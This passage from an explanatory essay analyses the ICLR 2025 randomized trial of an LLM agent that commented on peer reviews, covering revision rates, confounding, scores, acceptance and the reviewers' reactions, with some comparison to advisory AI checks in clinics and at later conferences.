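Penda's silent mode is easier to copy. Before showing a critic's comments to anyone, a developer can run it in the background and count how many of the faults it flags are fixed without its help. That count gives a baseline for measuring the critic's influence later. Penda's experience with timing also applies to AI agents. An agent may be unable to undo an email it has sent or a database change it has made, just as an officer may be reluctant to contradict what the patient has already heard.

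A blocking check on an AI system does little harm when nobody is waiting for the output, as with most drafts and overnight programming jobs. It does more harm when the work is urgent, because someone with the authority to grant exceptions has to be available and the person who needs one has to know how to ask. Clinicians in Philadelphia could phone a pharmacist for an exception, but two of their patients still waited three days.

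## AI comments on peer reviews: a randomized trial

Conference reviewers work under less time pressure than clinicians, and they can usually edit a review after submitting it. In late 2024, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, tested an advisory critic on nearly 19,000 of its reviews. Each paper gets about four reviews, which score it and list its strengths, weaknesses and open questions. Its authors then discuss the reviews with the reviewers during the rebuttal period, before the conference decides whether to accept the paper.

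*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The researchers built the critic, and several of them were also running the conference. The critic was an AI agent that read a new review alongside the submitted paper and sent the reviewer comments on the review. The reviewer could revise the review or ignore the comments. Only the reviewer and the program chairs could see the comments, which played no part in acceptance decisions.

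### How the agent wrote its comments

The agent looked for three faults:

- *Vagueness.* A reviewer might write that a paper lacks novelty without naming any similar work. The agent asked for specifics.
- *Misreadings.* A reviewer might ask for something already in the paper. The agent quoted the passage and asked whether it answered the question.
- *Unprofessional remarks.* A reviewer might write that the authors are unfit for research. The agent asked the reviewer to rephrase.

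The AI system was meant to improve the points a reviewer had already made, not to suggest new ones. One model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, filled all five roles. Two "actors" separately drafted comments, and an "aggregator" merged their lists. A "critic" then checked every quotation and factual claim against the paper and deleted trivial comments, and a "formatter" paired each remaining comment with the reviewer's original words.

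The comments then had to pass four automatic tests, also run by language models. They had to suggest an improvement instead of only praising the review, address the reviewer and not the paper's authors, add something to what the reviewer had written, and have the right format. If they failed, the agent started again, and after a second failure the reviewer received no comments. None of the tests checked whether a comment was correct, so correctness depended on the critic.

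Thakkar and colleagues had adjusted the agent until it passed every test on 50 poor reviews from the previous year. In the trial, it passed the tests for more than 96% of reviews. This shows that the agent could follow the rules on new reviews, but it doesn't measure how often the agent's advice was good.

The agent rarely pointed out misreadings, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the paper exactly. In nearly half of its comments, it asked reviewers to make a concern about methods more specific. The trial therefore mostly tests advice about how to express a criticism, and provides little evidence about whether reviewers will drop a wrong one.

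### Who received comments

Before reviewing began, the researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups. The agent would consider none of the reviews in the first group, half in the second and all in the third. This selected 22,467 reviews for comments and left 22,364 as controls.

The agent found nothing to improve in 2,692 of the selected reviews and failed its tests on another 829, which left 18,946 with comments. The share without comments was therefore 15.7% of the selected reviews. Thakkar and colleagues report it as less than 8% because they divide by all reviews in the trial.

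Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of the controls, so about a third of the revisions after a comment would probably have happened anyway. A review counted as revised only if it changed by more than a few characters. Changes in the first hour did not count because the agent waited an hour before commenting.

The gap of 17 percentage points leaves out the selected reviews that received no comments but keeps similar reviews among the controls, so it is not quite a randomized comparison. The published figures do not include a revision rate for the reviews left out. Even if reviewers revised none of them, the rate for all selected reviews would be 22.4%, or 13 points above the controls. The comments therefore clearly caused many revisions. At about 50 cents per review, each extra revision cost less than $4, not counting the reviewers' time.

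### Offering advice and taking it

The table gives the trial's main results, measured in words. The first two columns compare the randomly assigned groups. The last two divide the reviews that received comments by what the reviewer did next.

| | Controls | Selected for comments | Received comments, not revised | Received comments, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in length of review | +7.0 | +21.0 | +2.1 | +80.3 |
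| Length of authors' rebuttal | 807 | 855 | 840 | 896 |
| Length of reviewer's reply | 110 | 116 | 115 | 129 |

Only the first two columns show the effect of the advice. Reviews were assigned to them at random, so hard-working reviewers, weak papers and everything else should be spread about evenly between them. Selecting a review for comments made it 14 words longer on average. This average includes the many reviews that nobody revised. A conference deciding whether to offer comments should want them included, since many of its reviewers will ignore the comments.

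The 78-word gap between the last two columns does not measure the effect of taking the advice. Reviewers chose whether to revise, and those who submitted early revised more often. They may have been more conscientious or had more time, and either could also explain their longer replies to authors. The gap in review length also comes partly from how the groups are defined, since a group of only revised reviews will show more change than a group with none.

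A better comparison for the 80 words is the control group, whose reviews grew by an average of 7 words although reviewers revised only 9.4% of them. If the other control reviews did not change, the revised ones must have grown by an average of about 74 words. If the others grew by 2.1 words, like the unrevised reviews in the table, the revised ones grew by about 54. People who revise a review therefore add a lot of text even without AI comments, and the main effect of the comments was to make more people revise.

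A trial that randomizes only the offer of advice can still estimate the effect of taking it, under the strong assumption that the offer matters only because it leads some people to revise. The effect of each extra revision is then the offer's average effect divided by the extra share of people who revised. If selected reviews without comments were revised as often as controls, that share is about 14.5%, and dividing 14 words by 0.145 gives about 97 words per extra revision. This is probably too high, because comments may also have led people who would have revised anyway to write more.

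The same calculation gives an implausible result for rebuttals. Authors wrote 48 more words in reply to reviews selected for comments, which would mean about 330 more words for each extra revision. Yet rebuttals to revised reviews were only 56 words longer than rebuttals to unrevised ones. Authors also wrote 33 more words in reply to unrevised reviews than to controls, although they could not see the comments and the review text had hardly changed.

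One possible explanation is that authors who receive a more detailed review from one reviewer write longer answers to all of them, or that the comments led some reviewers to ask more during the discussion without changing their reviews. Part of the difference could also be chance. The same authors answer all the reviews of a paper, so their rebuttals probably have similar lengths, and on two-thirds of the papers the reviews were either all selected or all controls. The 44,831 reviews, which come from several thousand papers, therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent reviews would. Thakkar and colleagues report the rebuttal result as highly significant but do not mention adjusting for this.

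The researchers interpret the longer rebuttals as a sign of engagement. That may be right, but longer rebuttals are also more work for authors, and reviewers encouraged by an AI to ask for more experiments may ask for some that the paper doesn't need.

### Scores and acceptance

The comments had little effect on reviewers' verdicts. Before the rebuttal period, 8.1% of reviewers with comments changed at least one score, compared with 7.5% of controls. During the rebuttal period the figures were 31.7% and 30.6%. The average change in scores did not differ significantly between the randomized groups in either period.

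Reviewers who revised after a comment raised most of their scores by more during the rebuttal period than those who did not revise. This also compares people who made different choices, and a reviewer who is willing to rewrite a review may be more willing to reconsider a score.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant. With a third of the papers in the second group, the first group's acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 points lower to 3.3 points higher than the second's. Zou and Thakkar (2025), in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say that the null result fits the agent's purpose, which was to improve the discussion rather than argue for or against papers. But an increase of two or three points is still possible, and it would matter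 to a conference with more than 11,000 submissions.

### Counting the suggestions that reviewers used

Reviewers can revise a review without following the advice, so Thakkar and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the versions before and after. The model counted a suggestion as incorporated if the reviewer had clearly worked some part of it into the new text. By this measure, reviewers used at least one suggestion in 89% of the reviews they revised after a comment. They used 12,222 suggestions, about two-thirds of those on the revised reviews but only 17.5% of the 69,836 that the agent sent. The 17.5% is close to the 16.6% of AI code suggestions that open-source projects adopted, though the two measures differ.

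The researchers compared the model's labels with their own for 222 suggestions. They disagreed with it on 15 and, after looking again, decided that it had been right about 10. The model counted the other five as partly used and they did not, so the total of 12,222 may be slightly too high.

A larger problem is that some reviewers might have made the same changes without the advice. The researchers could have estimated how many by running the agent on the control reviews without showing reviewers its comments, as Penda did with AI Consult for officers without access.

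Reviewers can also use a suggestion in very different ways. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama. The agent pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. The comment corrected an oversight and led to a better question. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered only image classification. The agent offered two sample questions about other visual tasks, and the reviewer pasted both into the review word for word. The authors then had to answer questions written by the agent, which was not supposed to contribute its own ideas.

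### Whether the reviews improved

The direct evidence on quality is a comparison of 100 reviews before and after revision, made by two AI researchers who didn't know which version was which. They preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar summarize this as the feedback improving review quality in 89% of cases, which is too broad. All 100 reviews had received three or four suggestions, and the reviewers had used more than 60% of them. The figure therefore doesn't cover the 73% of reviews that stayed the same after a comment, or revisions in which the reviewer used little of the advice.

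The trial also didn't include a comparison with reviews revised without AI comments. People generally revise a text to improve it, so raters might prefer most revised reviews even if no AI had commented on them. Length may have influenced the raters too. Thakkar and colleagues cite research by Goldberg and colleagues in which length strongly biased people who evaluated peer reviews.

Matsubara (2025), in *Personal thoughts on a randomized study of LM-based review feedback agent at ICLR 2025*, objects that the trial never properly defines review quality and does not explain what qualified the two raters to judge it. He would have preferred the opinions of authors, reviewers and area chairs (who oversee the reviews of a group of papers). Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback*, had promised to survey all three groups, but the trial's 2025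 paper does not report a survey. Matsubara also wrongly complains that nobody discusses how accurately Claude judged which suggestions reviewers had used, since an appendix describes the check on 222 suggestions.

According to Liora's *Can AI Fix Peer Review?*, a version of the study has since appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

### Why reviewers ignored the comments

Some of the missing opinions come from *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), an independent study that surveyed 51 ICLR reviewers who had received comments and interviewed nine of them. Forty of the 51 said they had intended to revise their reviews, but only 29 did. Those 29 are 57% of respondents, more than twice the revision rate in the trial, so respondents were probably unusually interested in the tool or unusually diligent.

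On average, the reviewers rated the comments slightly relevant but not constructive. Those who ignored the comments often said that the advice was generic or that their reviews were already clear. One had asked for an additional experiment and explained why, and the agent then suggested asking the authors why they had not done it. Others objected to the timing. "Once I've finished writing, I won't go back and revise again," one reviewer said.

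More experienced reviewers revised less often, as veteran programmers did with AI comments on code. The correlation was modest (−0.30) and the only significant one of several the researchers tested, so it could be due to chance. Even if it is real, it is as hard to interpret as the finding about programmers.

Some reviewers admitted that the comments made their reviews clearer but still didn't find the comments useful. They saw reviewing as judging a paper's merits, and the agent's comments mostly prompted them to explain judgments they had already made. One reviewer who revised reported changing some wording but no decisions, which fits the trial's null results on scores and acceptance. Several also doubted that longer reviews were better. An area chair might disagree, because a bare statement that a paper isn't novel is hard to check.

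### Experiments at later conferences

As of October 2026, no conference appears to have repeated the trial. ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* does not mention the agent. That year, ICLR ran two AI-text detectors on all its reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated. These warnings were also advisory, since area chairs were only required to consider them when judging a review's quality. In 2026, ICML, another machine-learning conference, offered authors AI comments before they submitted their papers and did not show the comments to reviewers.

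The closest successor is an experiment at NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, but its results have not yet been published. For each paper, it randomly assigns a participating reviewer to work without AI, with a chatbot and little guidance, or with a chatbot and more structured guidance. Reviewers with a chatbot can consult it while writing, which avoids the complaint that advice came too late. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help was available. This would give a randomized comparison of review quality, as judged by people who use the reviews. The comparison would include reviewers who had access to the chatbot but never opened it. But all the reviewers and authors have to consent, so the results may not apply to those who would rather not use AI.
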